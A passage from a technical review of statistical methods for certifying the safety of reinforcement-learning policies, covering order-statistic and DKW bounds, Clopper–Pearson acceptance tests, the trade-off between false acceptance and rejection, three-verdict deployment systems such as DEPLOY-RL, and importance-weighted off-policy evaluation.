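Vincent and colleagues prove that a policy test based on such a bound has a false-acceptance rate of at most δ. Suppose the policy is unsafe, so its true quantile is below the threshold c. The evaluator accepts the policy only if the lower bound L is at least c. In that case L is above the true quantile, so the bound is wrong, which happens in at most a fraction δ of evaluations.

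The proof doesn't use any property specific to quantiles, so it also covers tests of the average or the tail average. It assumes that the runs are independent, that the simulator matches the real environment, and that the evaluator is testing one policy, not the best of several. By contrast, an evaluator who accepted whenever the fifth lowest of 100 scores was at least 60 would pass a robot that scores below 60 in exactly 5 percent of runs about 44 percent of the time.

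If a policy passes the safety test, an operator may also want a bound on another measure, such as its energy use. Vincent and colleagues recommend collecting new runs for this second bound.

They checked their bounds in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. To find a policy for each robot, they tried 100 sequences of 20 actions, kept the best ten, generated 100 new sequences resembling them, and repeated this for ten generations. They then ran the winning sequence 10,000 times from random starting states to estimate its true performance. They tested the quantile bound on Half Cheetah, a running robot, the tail-average bound on Swimmer, and the bounds on the average and the failure probability on Ant. For the failure test, they tripled the usual randomness in the starting state because Ant otherwise never failed.

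All four bounds reached 80 percent coverage. With 100 runs, the quantile and failure bounds were fairly tight, and the other two were rather loose. The researchers also compared their bounds on the quantile, the average and the tail average with alternatives from three earlier papers, and theirs were closer to the true value in every case.

These settings were lenient, though. With a tail level of 30 percent and 80 percent confidence, the quantile bound is the 26th lowest of 100 returns, while a plain estimate would be the 30th lowest. At the warehouse settings, the bound is the second lowest instead of the fifth. The experiments support the mathematics, but they don't show how tight the bounds are under a strict requirement.

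### The most accurate bound on a success rate

The Clopper–Pearson test's actual error rate is usually below the permitted rate because the number of bad runs is always a whole number. With a permitted rate of 5 percent, 59 flawless runs are enough because the chance of a false acceptance is at most 4.85 percent, whereas with 58 it could reach 5.1 percent.

In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) use up the remaining allowance with a random number. They study robots that learn by copying human demonstrations, which researchers often test in fewer than 50 real runs. The evaluator adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes and computes the lower bound on the success rate from the total. This bound has exactly the chosen confidence level and is "uniformly most accurate", meaning that for any value below the true success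 rate, no other bound with that confidence level is less likely to fall below that value.

Because the randomised test depends on a random number, two evaluators with identical data could reach opposite verdicts. If the warehouse robot completes 45 rounds without a bad one, the Clopper–Pearson test rejects it, but the randomised test accepts it if the random number is above 0.497. After any flawless record, even a single run, the randomised test's bound on the success rate is 100 percent whenever the random number exceeds 0.95. The error guarantee still holds, but few safety officers would want to defend a certificate obtained this way. An evaluator could also cheat by drawing a new random number after an unfavourable result.

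The researchers tested the bound on five simulated manipulation tasks after changing the colours of objects or surroundings. For each task, they computed 100 bounds at 95 percent confidence, each from 40 runs. Between 90 and 97 percent of the bounds were correct, depending on the task. The 90 percent result is a little surprising, because a valid method would produce a figure that low only about 3 percent of the time, but it came from just one of five tasks.

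They also tested a real robot that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50 runs, which gives a lower bound of 3.5 percent on its success rate. When the added objects were not red, it succeeded in 38 of 50, which gives a lower bound of 64.1 percent. A user who needs a success rate of 60 percent could accept the robot only in the second setting. With 50 runs, the bound is on average at most 11.8 percentage points below the true success rate, whatever that rate is.

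### Bounding the tail average

A bound on the tail average has to cover every quantile between 0 and α, so a single sorted return is not enough. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which applies to the whole distribution at once. Let F(x) be the true share of runs that return x or less, and Fₙ(x) the share among the n observed runs. For any δ up to one half, with probability at least 1−δ,

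F(x) ≤ Fₙ(x) + ε for every x, where ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The evaluator then works out the worst tail that this allows. A share ε of all runs might have the worst possible return, b. The lowest observed returns fill the rest of the tail, each with weight 1/n, until the total weight is α. If m is the number of observed returns that fit in completely, the lower bound is

(1/α) × [εb + (R(1) + … + R(m))/n + (α − ε − m/n) × R(m+1)].

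Without a known b, the first term could be arbitrarily low. An evaluator who doesn't want to clip the scores may be able to derive b from the task. For example, if a robot can lose at most 2 points per step and a run lasts 500 steps, no run can return less than −1,000.

If ε is larger than α, the worst possible return fills the entire tail and the bound equals b. Avoiding this takes at least ln(1/δ)/(2α²) runs, which is 600 at 95 percent confidence and a 5 percent tail. Even then, the bound is almost equal to b. A quantile bound from the DKW inequality would also need 600 runs, compared with 59 for the order-statistic bound.

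Policy A from the earlier comparison returns 80 in 96 percent of runs and 65 in the rest, and its true tail average is 68. Suppose the worst possible return is −100 and the observed shares match the true ones. After 1,000 runs, ε is 0.039 and the lower bound on the tail average is about −63, although no run has scored below 65. The bound doesn't reach the threshold of 60 until about 300,000 runs, whereas a quantile test would accept the same policy after 59 runs.

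Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues replace the DKW value of ε with the smallest value that keeps the guarantee. The improvement is noticeable mainly with few runs, so it would do little for policy A. An operator who cares about severity can gain more from a tighter floor, if the task has one.

### One policy in many warehouses

Fifty-nine rounds in one warehouse are evidence about that warehouse only. A manufacturer who sells the robot widely needs to know how it will perform in untested buildings. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for this situation. It assumes that the evaluator can draw tasks (here, warehouses) at random from the same unknown population as future tasks and run the policy several times in each.

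In the warehouse case, each building is a task, and the manufacturer might require that at least 95 percent of the rounds in a building are good. The evaluator first computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the share of good rounds in each building. The confidence level for these bounds is 1−β, and β has to be very small because there are so many bounds. The evaluator then counts the buildings whose bound reaches 95 percent and uses the count to compute an upper bound on ε, here the share of all buildings that fall short of the requirement.

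The second step has to allow for errors in the first. The evaluator chooses a number K, assumes that at least K of the bounds that reached 95 percent are correct, and solves

P(Y ≤ n − K) = δ/(n + 1) − P(fewer than K of those bounds are correct),

where n is the number of buildings tested and Y is a binomial count with n trials and success probability ε. The left side is the Clopper–Pearson calculation again, with buildings in place of runs and n − K of them counted as failures. On the right is the permitted error, less the chance that too many of the individual bounds are wrong. Dividing δ by n + 1 lets the evaluator try every K and keep the best result.

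The allowance substantially reduces the share of buildings that can be certified. With 200 buildings, β = 0.0001 and 99 percent overall confidence, a robot that clears the level in every building is certified for about 93 percent of all buildings. If the evaluator knew the exact share of good rounds in each building, the same record would be enough for 97.7 percent.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on a grid with two slippery bridges, two simulated walking or running robots with varying mass and size, and a robot that visits zones in a prescribed order. They repeated the sampling ten times for each setting and compared the average certificates with estimates from ten million runs per environment. The certificates never exceeded the estimated share of tasks that met the requirement, and they were closest to it when that share was high.

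A manufacturer may instead want a limit on bad rounds across all buildings. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that a guarantee about one run in a new task needs independent pairs of task and run, so the evaluator can use only one run from each task. The 59-run rule would then require one round in each of 59 buildings. Ten rounds in each of six buildings would not be independent, because rounds in the same building share its floor and layout.

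### Verdicts after 100 and 2,000 runs

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, checked whether a longer evaluation would change their conclusions. They used recorded data to train five policies for each of 15 simulated tasks, and called the result safe if the average penalty was within a budget of 20 or 25 points. They first ran each policy 100 times and later ran it 2,000 more times. All 15 verdicts stayed the same, with 12 tasks safe and three unsafe.

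This is encouraging, but the verdicts concern averages over five policies, and most of the averages were well away from the budget. In one task, the average penalty was 21 against a budget of 25, so the verdict was "safe", although two of the five policies exceeded the budget, with averages of 59 and 28. The verdicts also don't use a confidence bound. When Haroon and Fleming computed 90 percent upper bounds on the average penalty from the 2,000 runs, the bounds for all five policies were within the budget in only ten tasks. They explain that 100 runs would be too few for this bound however good the results, because a single run can incur a penalty of up to 1,000 points.

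The choice of criterion made more difference than the extra runs. Haroon and Fleming also counted how often each policy went over budget in its first 100 runs, and computed 90 percent Clopper–Pearson limits from the combined 500 runs per task. The limit was below 5 percent in only three of the 15 tasks, so nine of the 12 tasks judged "safe" would fail under a rule like the warehouse operator's.

### Predicting the next return

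Vincent, Feldman and Schwager adapted their quantile bound from conformal prediction, a family of methods for putting limits on a future observation. The common version, split conformal prediction, divides the recorded runs into two parts. The evaluator uses the first part to train a model that predicts the return from the starting state, such as the dock and the load. The evaluator then records how far each return in the second part, the calibration runs, fell short of its prediction. The split is necessary because a model usually fits its training data too well, so shortfalls measured on the training runs would be too small.

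With 100 calibration runs, the evaluator takes the fifth-largest shortfall and subtracts it from the prediction for the next run. If the model predicts 88 and the fifth-largest shortfall is 20, the lower limit is 68. The chance that the next run falls below its limit is 5 in 101, just under 5 percent, by the same reasoning as for the lowest of 19 scores. This reasoning requires only that the order of the runs carries no information. That condition, called exchangeability, is slightly weaker than independence.

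As with the 19 scores, more than 5 percent of all future runs may fall below their limits. This happens in about 44 percent of evaluations with 100 calibration runs. With 1,000 it still happens in about 48 percent, but the share of future runs below their limits then typically differs from 5 percent by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 2 points with 100. The 95 percent is an average over starting states, so the limits could hold for 99 percent of rounds from the north dock and only 91 percent from the south.

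A prediction limit helps the operator decide whether to send the robot on its next round, given its dock and load. Approving the policy for thousands of rounds calls for a confidence bound, because the operator will rely on the same calibration sample throughout. The evaluator can get one from the same 100 shortfalls by using the second largest instead of the fifth largest. This lowers the limit for each round, but gives 96 percent confidence that no more than 5 percent of future rounds will have returns below their limits.

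## Setting the confidence level: false acceptance against false rejection

The binomial test sets a limit on bad runs for any given confidence level, but the evaluator must choose the level. At a higher level, the test accepts fewer unsafe policies but rejects more safe ones. Suppose the warehouse operator tests two policies for 100 runs each. One has a 5 percent chance of a bad run, just enough to make it unsafe, and the other is safe, with a 1 percent chance.

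### Error rates with 100 runs

| Confidence level | Bad runs allowed | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 3.7% | 26.4% |
| 95% | 1 | 3.7% | 26.4% |
| 99% | 0 | 0.6% | 63.4% |

At 95 percent confidence, a policy passes if it has at most one bad run. The unsafe policy has a 0.6 percent chance of no bad runs and a 3.1 percent chance of exactly one, so it passes 3.7 percent of the time. For the safe policy, those chances are 36.6 and 37.0 percent, so it passes 73.6 percent of the time and fails 26.4 percent of the time.

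The rows for 90 and 95 percent are identical because the number of bad runs is a whole number. Allowing two bad runs would raise false acceptance to 11.8 percent, which is too high for either level, while allowing one keeps it at 3.7 percent, which is low enough for both. The test therefore allows at most one bad run at every level from 88.2 to 96.3 percent. Moving from 90 to 95 percent adds no protection, but moving from 95 to 97 percent more than doubles the false rejections. Above 99.4 percent, the test cannot accept a policy even if all 100 runs are flawless.

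The permitted rate of false acceptance is a worst case, because a policy exactly at the limit is the hardest unsafe one to catch. A policy with 10 percent bad runs passes the 95 percent test about once in 3,000 evaluations. The test does not cap the rate of false rejection. A policy with 4 percent bad runs is safe by the operator's definition but fails the same test 91 percent of the time.

### Operating curves and the number of runs

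An operating curve plots the chance of acceptance against the true share of bad runs. Vincent and colleagues drew such curves for their Ant test (at least 70 percent good runs, at 80 percent confidence) with 10, 50, 100 and 500 runs. A policy that succeeds 80 percent of the time passes 38 percent of tests with 10 runs, 71 percent with 50, 91 percent with 100 and nearly all with 500. As the number of runs grows, the curve approaches a step that perfectly separates safe policies from unsafe ones.

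For the warehouse, here are points on the operating curves of three tests at 95 percent confidence.

| True share of bad runs | 59 runs, none bad | 100 runs, at most one bad | 181 runs, at most four bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% pass | 91% pass | 99.8% pass |
| 1% | 55% | 74% | 96% |
| 2% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 3% | 17% | 19% | 37% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.004% |

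The 59-run test is the shortest that any policy can pass, but it rejects the policy with 1 percent bad runs 45 percent of the time. With 181 runs, that falls to about 4 percent. Across these three tests, the extra runs reduce false rejection and leave false acceptance almost unchanged. An operator can also use extra runs to reduce both. With 200 runs and four bad ones allowed, false acceptance is 2.6 percent and false rejection is 5.2 percent, both lower than with 100 runs and one allowed.

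An evaluator can plan the number of runs by fixing both error rates in advance, as value alignment verification does when it tests whether an agent's values match a person's. Let q₀ be the limit on bad runs and q₁ the true share for a safe policy that ought to pass. A normal approximation gives

n ≈ [(z_a √(q₀(1 − q₀)) + z_b √(q₁(1 − q₁))) / (q₀ − q₁)]²,

where z_a and z_b are the normal quantiles for the permitted false acceptance and false rejection, 1.645 for a rate of 5 percent. With both rates at 5 percent and a 5 percent limit, the formula gives about 170 runs for a policy with 1 percent bad runs. (The exact answer is 181.) It gives about 385 runs for a policy with 2 percent, 1,020 for 3 percent and 4,600 for 4 percent. The gap between the policy and the limit enters as a square, so halving it multiplies the number of runs by roughly four.

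This problem arose in *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which used 10,000 runs per test. The paper describes an acceptance test for buyers who can run a vendor's policy but can't inspect it. A run fails if the agent misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, so a policy can't pass by ending every run before anything goes wrong. One simulated car missed its goal in 1.64 percent of runs and exceeded the budget in 3.00 percent. In total, 4.60 percent of its runs failed, which is below the 5 percent limit, but the upper confidence bound was 5.10 percent, so the test rejected the car.

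The bound was that high partly because GS and colleagues corrected for testing each policy under nine noise settings. Without that correction, a 95 percent bound would have been about 4.96 percent and the car would have passed. If the car's true failure rate is 4.6 percent, it would need about 31,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of passing a single test at 95 percent confidence.

GS and colleagues also list the number of runs needed at 90 percent confidence. A policy with no failures needs 45 runs, one with ten failures needs 306, and one with 100 failures needs 2,275, an observed failure rate of 4.4 percent. They suggest that evaluators start with a few runs and add more only while a pass still looks feasible. But an evaluator who accepts a policy after 45 runs without a failure, and otherwise continues to 77 runs and allows one failure, would accept a borderline policy 14.5 percent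 of the time instead of the permitted 10 percent.

### The cheapest confidence level

The error rates show what each level does, but choosing between levels requires a view of how bad the two errors are. Let p be the share of candidates that are unsafe, a the rate of false acceptance and b the rate of false rejection. If the errors cost C_a and C_b, the expected cost per candidate is

p × a × C_a + (1 − p) × b × C_b.

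Suppose half the candidates are unsafe, accepting an unsafe policy costs 100,000 euros in damage and downtime, and rejecting a safe one costs 20,000 euros in lost work. With 100 runs, the expected cost per candidate is about 6,700 euros at 80 percent confidence, 4,500 at 95 percent and 6,600 at 99 percent. The 95 percent rule is the cheapest of the three, although this depends on the assumed costs of the two errors.

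To find out when it stops being the cheapest, consider what happens when the operator allows one more bad run.

1. Going from one allowed bad run to two adds 8.1 percentage points to false acceptance, which is the chance that the unsafe policy has exactly two bad runs.
2. It takes 18.5 points off false rejection, which is the chance that the safe policy has exactly two.
3. The change therefore saves money if p × 8.1 × C_a is less than (1 − p) × 18.5 × C_b. With half the candidates unsafe, this means that C_a is less than about 2.3 times C_b.
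4. Going from none to one adds 3.1 points and takes off 37.0, so it saves money if C_a is less than about 11.9 times C_b.

With half the candidates unsafe, the 95 percent rule is therefore best only if a false acceptance is between 2.3 and 11.9 times as bad as a false rejection. This table uses the same calculation to give the range of C_a / C_b over which each rule is best for other mixtures of candidates.

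| Unsafe candidates | Allow two (80% rule) | Allow one (95% rule) | Allow none (99% rule) | Accept nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 3.9 to 20 | 20 to 107 | 107 to 556 | Above 556 |
| Half | 0.44 to 2.3 | 2.3 to 11.9 | 11.9 to 62 | Above 62 |
| Nine in ten | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 1.3 | 1.3 to 6.9 | Above 6.9 |

In the last column, the operator would do better to reject every candidate than to rely on 100 runs, even if every run is flawless. If a bad policy could injure someone, the cost ratio might well be 1,000. At that ratio, with half the candidates unsafe, the operator would need at least 168 flawless runs to justify accepting a policy.

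The formula can also be used to calculate how much extra runs are worth. At the original costs, a test that allows four bad runs out of 200 has an expected cost of about 1,800 euros per candidate, which is 2,700 euros less than the 95 percent rule with 100 runs. The second hundred runs are therefore worth doing if they cost less than about 27 euros each. Simulator runs usually cost less than that, but runs on a real warehouse floor may not.

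All these figures assume that there are only two kinds of candidate. Real candidates vary by degree, and a policy with 5.1 percent bad runs does hardly more damage than one with 4.9. A fuller calculation would replace the two types with a distribution over the share of bad runs and let the harm from acceptance rise with that share. The evaluator may also be unable to put a figure on C_a, but can still work backwards from a confidence level to the ratio of harms it implies. An operator who applies the 95 percent rule when nine in ten candidates are unsafe is behaving as if a false acceptance were at most 1.3 times as bad as a false rejection, and few operators would agree with that ratio.

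### How many accepted policies are unsafe

As the earlier example with 180 unsafe and 20 safe policies showed, a 5 percent limit on false acceptance doesn't mean that at most 5 percent of accepted policies are unsafe. That share also depends on the mixture of candidates:

share unsafe among accepted = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)].

Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidate policies are unsafe, with 5 percent bad runs, and the other 100 are safe, with 1 percent. About 33 of the unsafe policies and 74 of the safe ones pass under the 95 percent rule, so 31 percent of the accepted policies are unsafe. If only 500 of the candidates were unsafe, 4.8 percent of the accepted policies would be unsafe, which is close to 5 percent only by coincidence.

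| Unsafe candidates | Unsafe among accepted, 80% rule | 95% rule | 99% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Half | 11.4% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Nine in ten | 53.6% | 31% | 12.7% |

When most candidates are unsafe, about one in eight policies accepted under the 99 percent rule is still unsafe, and the rule rejects 63 of the 100 safe ones. Improving the pool of candidates would help more than raising the confidence level. If the operator first screened out enough bad policies to reduce the unsafe share of candidates to half, the 95 percent rule would accept twice as many of the safe policies as the 99 percent rule did without screening, and a smaller share of the policies it accepted would be unsafe.

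The operator rarely knows what share of candidates is unsafe, but the pass rate gives a rough idea of it. With these two kinds of candidate, the 95 percent rule passes 39 percent of all candidates if half are unsafe and 11 percent if nine in ten are. A low pass rate therefore suggests that the unsafe share is high, which is a reason to distrust the few policies that pass.

### Where the 95 percent convention comes from

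The 95 percent level comes from a convention in statistics, not from the costs of accepting unsafe machines. *On the origins of the .05 level of statistical significance* credits the statistician R. A. Fisher with the first formal statement of the 5 percent criterion, in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), but scientists were already moving toward fixed levels around 1900. They expressed these levels in "probable errors". Half of a bell curve lies within one probable error of the average. Chance produces a result at least three probable errors from the average, or about two standard deviations, about 4 percent of the time. Fisher adopted these conventions and restated them as probabilities.

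Fisher called the 5 percent significance level arbitrary but convenient. He meant researchers to use it to decide which results to ignore, and he did not consider a phenomenon established until the researcher could design experiments that rarely failed to show it. *In Defense of R. A. Fisher* (2010), a letter to *American Scientist* by one of Fisher's last undergraduate students, complains that critics of the level hadn't read the passage that introduced it. The letter describes the level as one that people who don't understand significance tests "religiously adhere to".

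The warehouse test is closer to the tradition of Neyman and Pearson (1933), who in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* treated testing as controlling two kinds of error and left the balance between them to the investigator. Birnbaum (1977) gives the standard example of a test as a decision, in which a lamp manufacturer tests a sample of lamps to decide whether to market the whole batch. The operator has the same problem, with a robot policy in place of the batch and trial runs in place of the sample, and nothing in that problem gives a particular reason to choose 5 percent.

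Some critics want a stricter level than 5 percent. *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XXI*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, traces the proposal to use 0.5 percent to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1885 and supports it. For the warehouse robot, that level would require at least 104 flawless runs, and the policy with 1 percent bad runs would pass only 35 percent of the time. Whether the extra protection is worthwhile again depends on the costs. Torbeck, in a column for the pharmaceutical industry, asks whether being wrong 5 percent of the time is acceptable, and quotes another writer who says the 5 percent level persists because of tradition.

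The best argument for a conventional confidence level is that it stops evaluators from choosing the level after they have seen the results, but any level does this if the evaluator commits to it beforehand. If the robot has two bad runs in 100, it fails at 95 percent confidence, but an operator eager to deploy it could lower the level to 88 percent and pass it. An operator willing to do this has a false-acceptance rate of 11.8 percent, whatever level appears on the certificate. *ActiveEvidence* (2026) fixed the confidence level and the target risk before looking at 500 test runs for each of three policies. One policy exceeded its budget in 31 runs and failed, with an upper bound of 8.2 percent. The other two exceeded theirs in 13 and 8 runs and passed, with bounds of 4.1 and 2.8 percent. On new cases, the two approved policies had violation rates of 2.5 and 1.8 percent, both below their bounds.

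Researchers who test policies don't all use 95 percent. Vincent and colleagues used 80 percent, and GS and colleagues used 90. Theocharous and colleagues reported their results in "risk plots", which show the lower bound on performance at every confidence level. The warehouse robot whose lowest scores were 41, 63 and 66 would have a bound of 66 at 80 percent, 63 at 95 percent and 41 at 99 percent. With a threshold of 60, the plot would show that the robot passes at 95 percent and fails at 99. A plot like this is a good way to report evidence, but the operator still needs to choose a level before seeing it.

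### Not enough evidence

So far, policies with too little evidence of safety have counted as rejected. Jiang and Yang's "continue" verdict treats them separately. The method that Theocharous and colleagues used to improve recommendation policies had an earlier version of this verdict. It returned either a new policy that had passed the safety test or the message "No Solution Found", in which case the old policy stayed in use.

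The warehouse operator can reach three verdicts by using the binomial test to check for both safety and danger. With 100 runs, at most one bad run is convincing evidence of safety at 95 percent confidence. Ten or more are convincing evidence of danger, because a policy with a bad share of 5 percent or less would have that many in under 3 percent of evaluations. Two to nine bad runs are inconclusive.

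| True share of bad runs | Accepted | Not enough evidence | Found unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 26% | Practically never |
| 5% | 3.7% | 93.5% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 0.03% | 45% | 55% |

Almost every failure of the safe policy now falls in the middle column. The operator who gets this verdict can order more runs instead of scrapping the policy, which makes a false rejection cheaper. If it now costs 5,000 euros instead of 20,000, a false acceptance costs 20 times as much as a false rejection, and the 99 percent rule becomes the best one when half the candidates are unsafe. (As before, the plan has to include any later runs from the start.)

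Penalties for wrong decisions can also set the boundaries of the middle verdict. *CATWAY* (2026) does this for a robot that can execute an instruction, refuse it or ask for clarification. Executing an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 20, and refusing a clear one has a penalty of 4. Asking has a penalty of 1 if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot minimises its expected penalty by executing when the probability that the instruction is unsafe is below 1 in 19 (5.3 percent), refusing when it is above 60 percent, and asking in between. The 5.3 percent threshold comes from these penalties, not from the conventional 5 percent level. If the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction were 100, the threshold would be about 1 percent.

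### DEPLOY-RL

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) builds the third verdict into a system for industrial controllers. For each policy, the system outputs "deploy", "no-deploy" or "abstain", and when it abstains, a conventional controller runs the plant. The researchers tested it on simulations of a paper mill and of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant.

A policy's score in each scenario combines how often it breaks the limits, how bad its worst results are and how long it takes to recover. A score below 0.8 is a failure, and the policy is unsafe if it fails in more than 5 percent of scenarios drawn from the conditions its operator expects. The system looks for the conditions under which the policy begins to fail, rather than using the binomial test from the warehouse. It summarises what it finds, and a neural network turns the summary into a predicted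 risk p̂ between 0 and 1. The next steps correct for the network's mistakes.

1. The researchers take 500 calibration policies whose failure rates they have measured separately. They set y to 1 for each unsafe policy and 0 for each safe one.
2. Each policy gets an error score, s = max(0, y − p̂), which is large if the policy is unsafe and the network thought it was safe. For a safe policy it is always zero.
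3. They sort the 500 scores and take the 451st smallest as the margin m.
4. For a new policy, the system deploys if p̂ + m is at most 0.05. It answers "no-deploy" if p̂ is above 0.05, and abstains in all other cases.

Averaged over the two plants, 4.4 percent of the deployed policies were unsafe, which the paper calls the false-go rate. The system reached a definite verdict for 88.6 percent of policies. The competing method with the lowest false-go rate, which relied on disagreement among several networks, had a rate of 8.6 percent and decided 79.8 percent of cases. Without the option to abstain, the system's own false-go rate rose to 16.4 percent, so this third verdict accounted for much of its low rate.

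The 88.6 percent coverage includes policies that the system refused to deploy. A safe policy that gets a "no-deploy" verdict counts as much as one that is deployed, so a system that refused every policy would have full coverage. High coverage means that the system leaves few policies undecided, but it doesn't limit the false rejection rate.

### What the DEPLOY-RL guarantee limits

Jang and colleagues prove that if the new policy comes from the same population as the calibration policies, then

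P(the system deploys the policy and the policy is unsafe) ≤ 10 percent.

This limits the share of all candidates that are both unsafe and accepted. The binomial test limits the chance that an unsafe policy is accepted, and the false-go rate is the share of deployed policies that are unsafe. For the warehouse test with 100 runs and one bad run allowed, the three quantities are as follows.

| Unsafe candidates | Unsafe policies that pass | Candidates that are unsafe and pass | Accepted policies that are unsafe |
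|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.7% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Nine in ten | 3.7% | 3.3% | 31% |

If fewer than 10 percent of candidates are unsafe, the guarantee in DEPLOY-RL holds for any rule, including one that deploys everything. Safe calibration policies always have an error score of zero, so if at most 49 of the 500 are unsafe, the 451st smallest score, which sets the system's margin, is also zero. The system then never abstains, and it deploys every policy whose predicted risk is at most 5 percent, with no correction for the network's mistakes.

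With 50 or more unsafe calibration policies, the margin can become so large that the system deploys nothing. The system can deploy a policy only if the margin is at most 0.05, which requires the network to have predicted a risk of at least 95 percent for all but 49 of the unsafe calibration policies. If 150 are unsafe, for instance, at least 101 need a prediction that high. The network therefore has to predict the probability that a policy is unsafe rather than its failure rate. If an unsafe policy fails in 20 percent of scenarios and the network correctly predicts that rate, the policy's error score is 0.8, and 50 such policies would block every deployment.

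The experiments did better than the guarantee requires. The guarantee permits up to 10 percent of all candidates to be both deployed and unsafe. In the experiments that share was at most 4.4 percent, because 4.4 percent of the deployed policies were unsafe. But the guarantee doesn't ensure a low false-go rate elsewhere. If the system deployed only a quarter of the candidates, the guarantee would still allow 40 percent of those to be unsafe.

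*ProbeID* (2026), a method for checking that a language-model agent is still connected to the right software tool, has a guarantee of the same kind but warns that the error rate among decided cases can be as high as δ divided by the share of cases decided. A method that rarely decides can therefore be wrong much more often than δ when it does.

Haroon and Fleming measured how large this difference can get. They certify training data instead of policies. A selection of recorded runs gets a certificate if a check of 200 labelled runs indicates that at most 25 percent of the selection is unsafe. The guarantee limits the chance of issuing a wrong certificate to 10 percent. They repeated the check 2,000 times for each task and each of three versions of the scoring model.

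| Task | Checks that led to a certificate | Checks that led to a wrong certificate | Certificates that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |

The guarantee holds on all three tasks, by nearly the same margin. But in PointGoal2, even the safest selection was more than 25 percent unsafe, so every certificate came from a lucky sample.

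Haroon and Fleming's remedy is to issue each certificate with an estimate of how often the procedure would certify. Dividing the 10 percent by a cautiously low version of that estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the certificate is wrong. In trials, this limit was high enough in all 24 cases where the procedure certified at least a tenth of the time. It was too low in 15 of the other 16 cases, because the data that happened to lead to a certificate also made certification look more common than it was.

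The same division would work for DEPLOY-RL, with the share of candidates deployed in place of the certification rate. An operator who applies it should also check how the researchers labelled the calibration policies. The guarantee applies to failure rates measured on a limited number of scenarios, and Jang and colleagues consider 500 enough to make labelling errors unimportant. But even with 500 scenarios, a policy with a true failure rate of 6 percent has about a 20 percent chance of being labelled safe.

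## Testing a policy from data collected under another policy

Every test so far has required running the policy, at least in a simulator. Sometimes there is no good simulator and a real run could hurt someone. A hospital can't use an untested dosing rule to anaesthetise 59 patients just to find out whether the rule is safe. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lists automatic anaesthesia among the applications that such safety concerns have held back. But the hospital usually has records from the policy it already uses, and so does the warehouse. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to judge a new policy before anyone runs it.

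### Importance weights

Suppose the warehouse robot chooses twice per round between a short route through a busy aisle and a long route around it. The old policy picks each route half the time, while the new policy picks the long route 80 percent of the time. Rounds with two short routes make up 25 percent of the old policy's rounds but would make up 4 percent of the new one's. The evaluator corrects for this by giving each such round an importance weight of 0.04/0.25, or 0.16, which means it counts as 0.16 of a round.

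In general, the weight of a run with T steps is

ρ = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that a policy chooses action a in state s. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the warehouse works. The probability of a run also depends on events such as someone stepping into the aisle, but given the robot's actions these are equally likely under both policies, so they cancel.

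Here is a log of five rounds under the old policy, sorted by return.

| Return | Routes | Weight | Weight / 5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | Short, short | 0.16 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 66 | Short, long | 0.64 | 0.128 | 0.160 |
| 74 | Long, short | 0.64 | 0.128 | 0.288 |
| 78 | Long, long | 2.56 | 0.512 | 0.800 |
| 90 | Short, long | 0.64 | 0.128 | 0.928 |

The running total estimates the share of the new policy's rounds that would score at or below each return. The estimated 5 percent quantile is 66, the first return at which the total reaches 0.05. For the old policy, each round counts as one fifth, so the estimated quantile is 52. With a threshold of 60, only the new policy looks safe.

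The total is 0.928 instead of 1 because this log happens to contain slightly too few of the rounds that the new policy favours. If the last round had also taken the long route twice, the total would have been 1.312. Dividing each weight by the total makes the weights sum to 1 and usually makes the estimate steadier, but it adds a small bias. Either way, 66 is only an estimate, and five rounds are far too few to judge whether the new policy is safe.

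### A lower bound on the average return

To get a lower confidence bound on the new policy's average return, Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply each by its weight. The average of these weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's average rescaled return, but a few weighted returns can be very large.

Their first test used 20-step runs of a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, since a ratio of just under 3 at every step multiplies out to a billion over 20 steps. But in 100,000 runs, the largest weighted return was about 316 and the average was 0.191. The researchers computed 95 percent lower bounds from these runs in four ways.

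| Method | Lower bound on the average return |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 |
| Truncation | 0.154 |

Hoeffding's inequality subtracts a margin proportional to the largest possible value divided by √n. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the observed variance and divides the largest possible value by roughly n, which helps but not nearly enough. Both give lower bounds below 0, which are useless because no return can be below 0. Anderson's inequality depends only on the largest value observed, but it requires all the runs to come from a single old policy.

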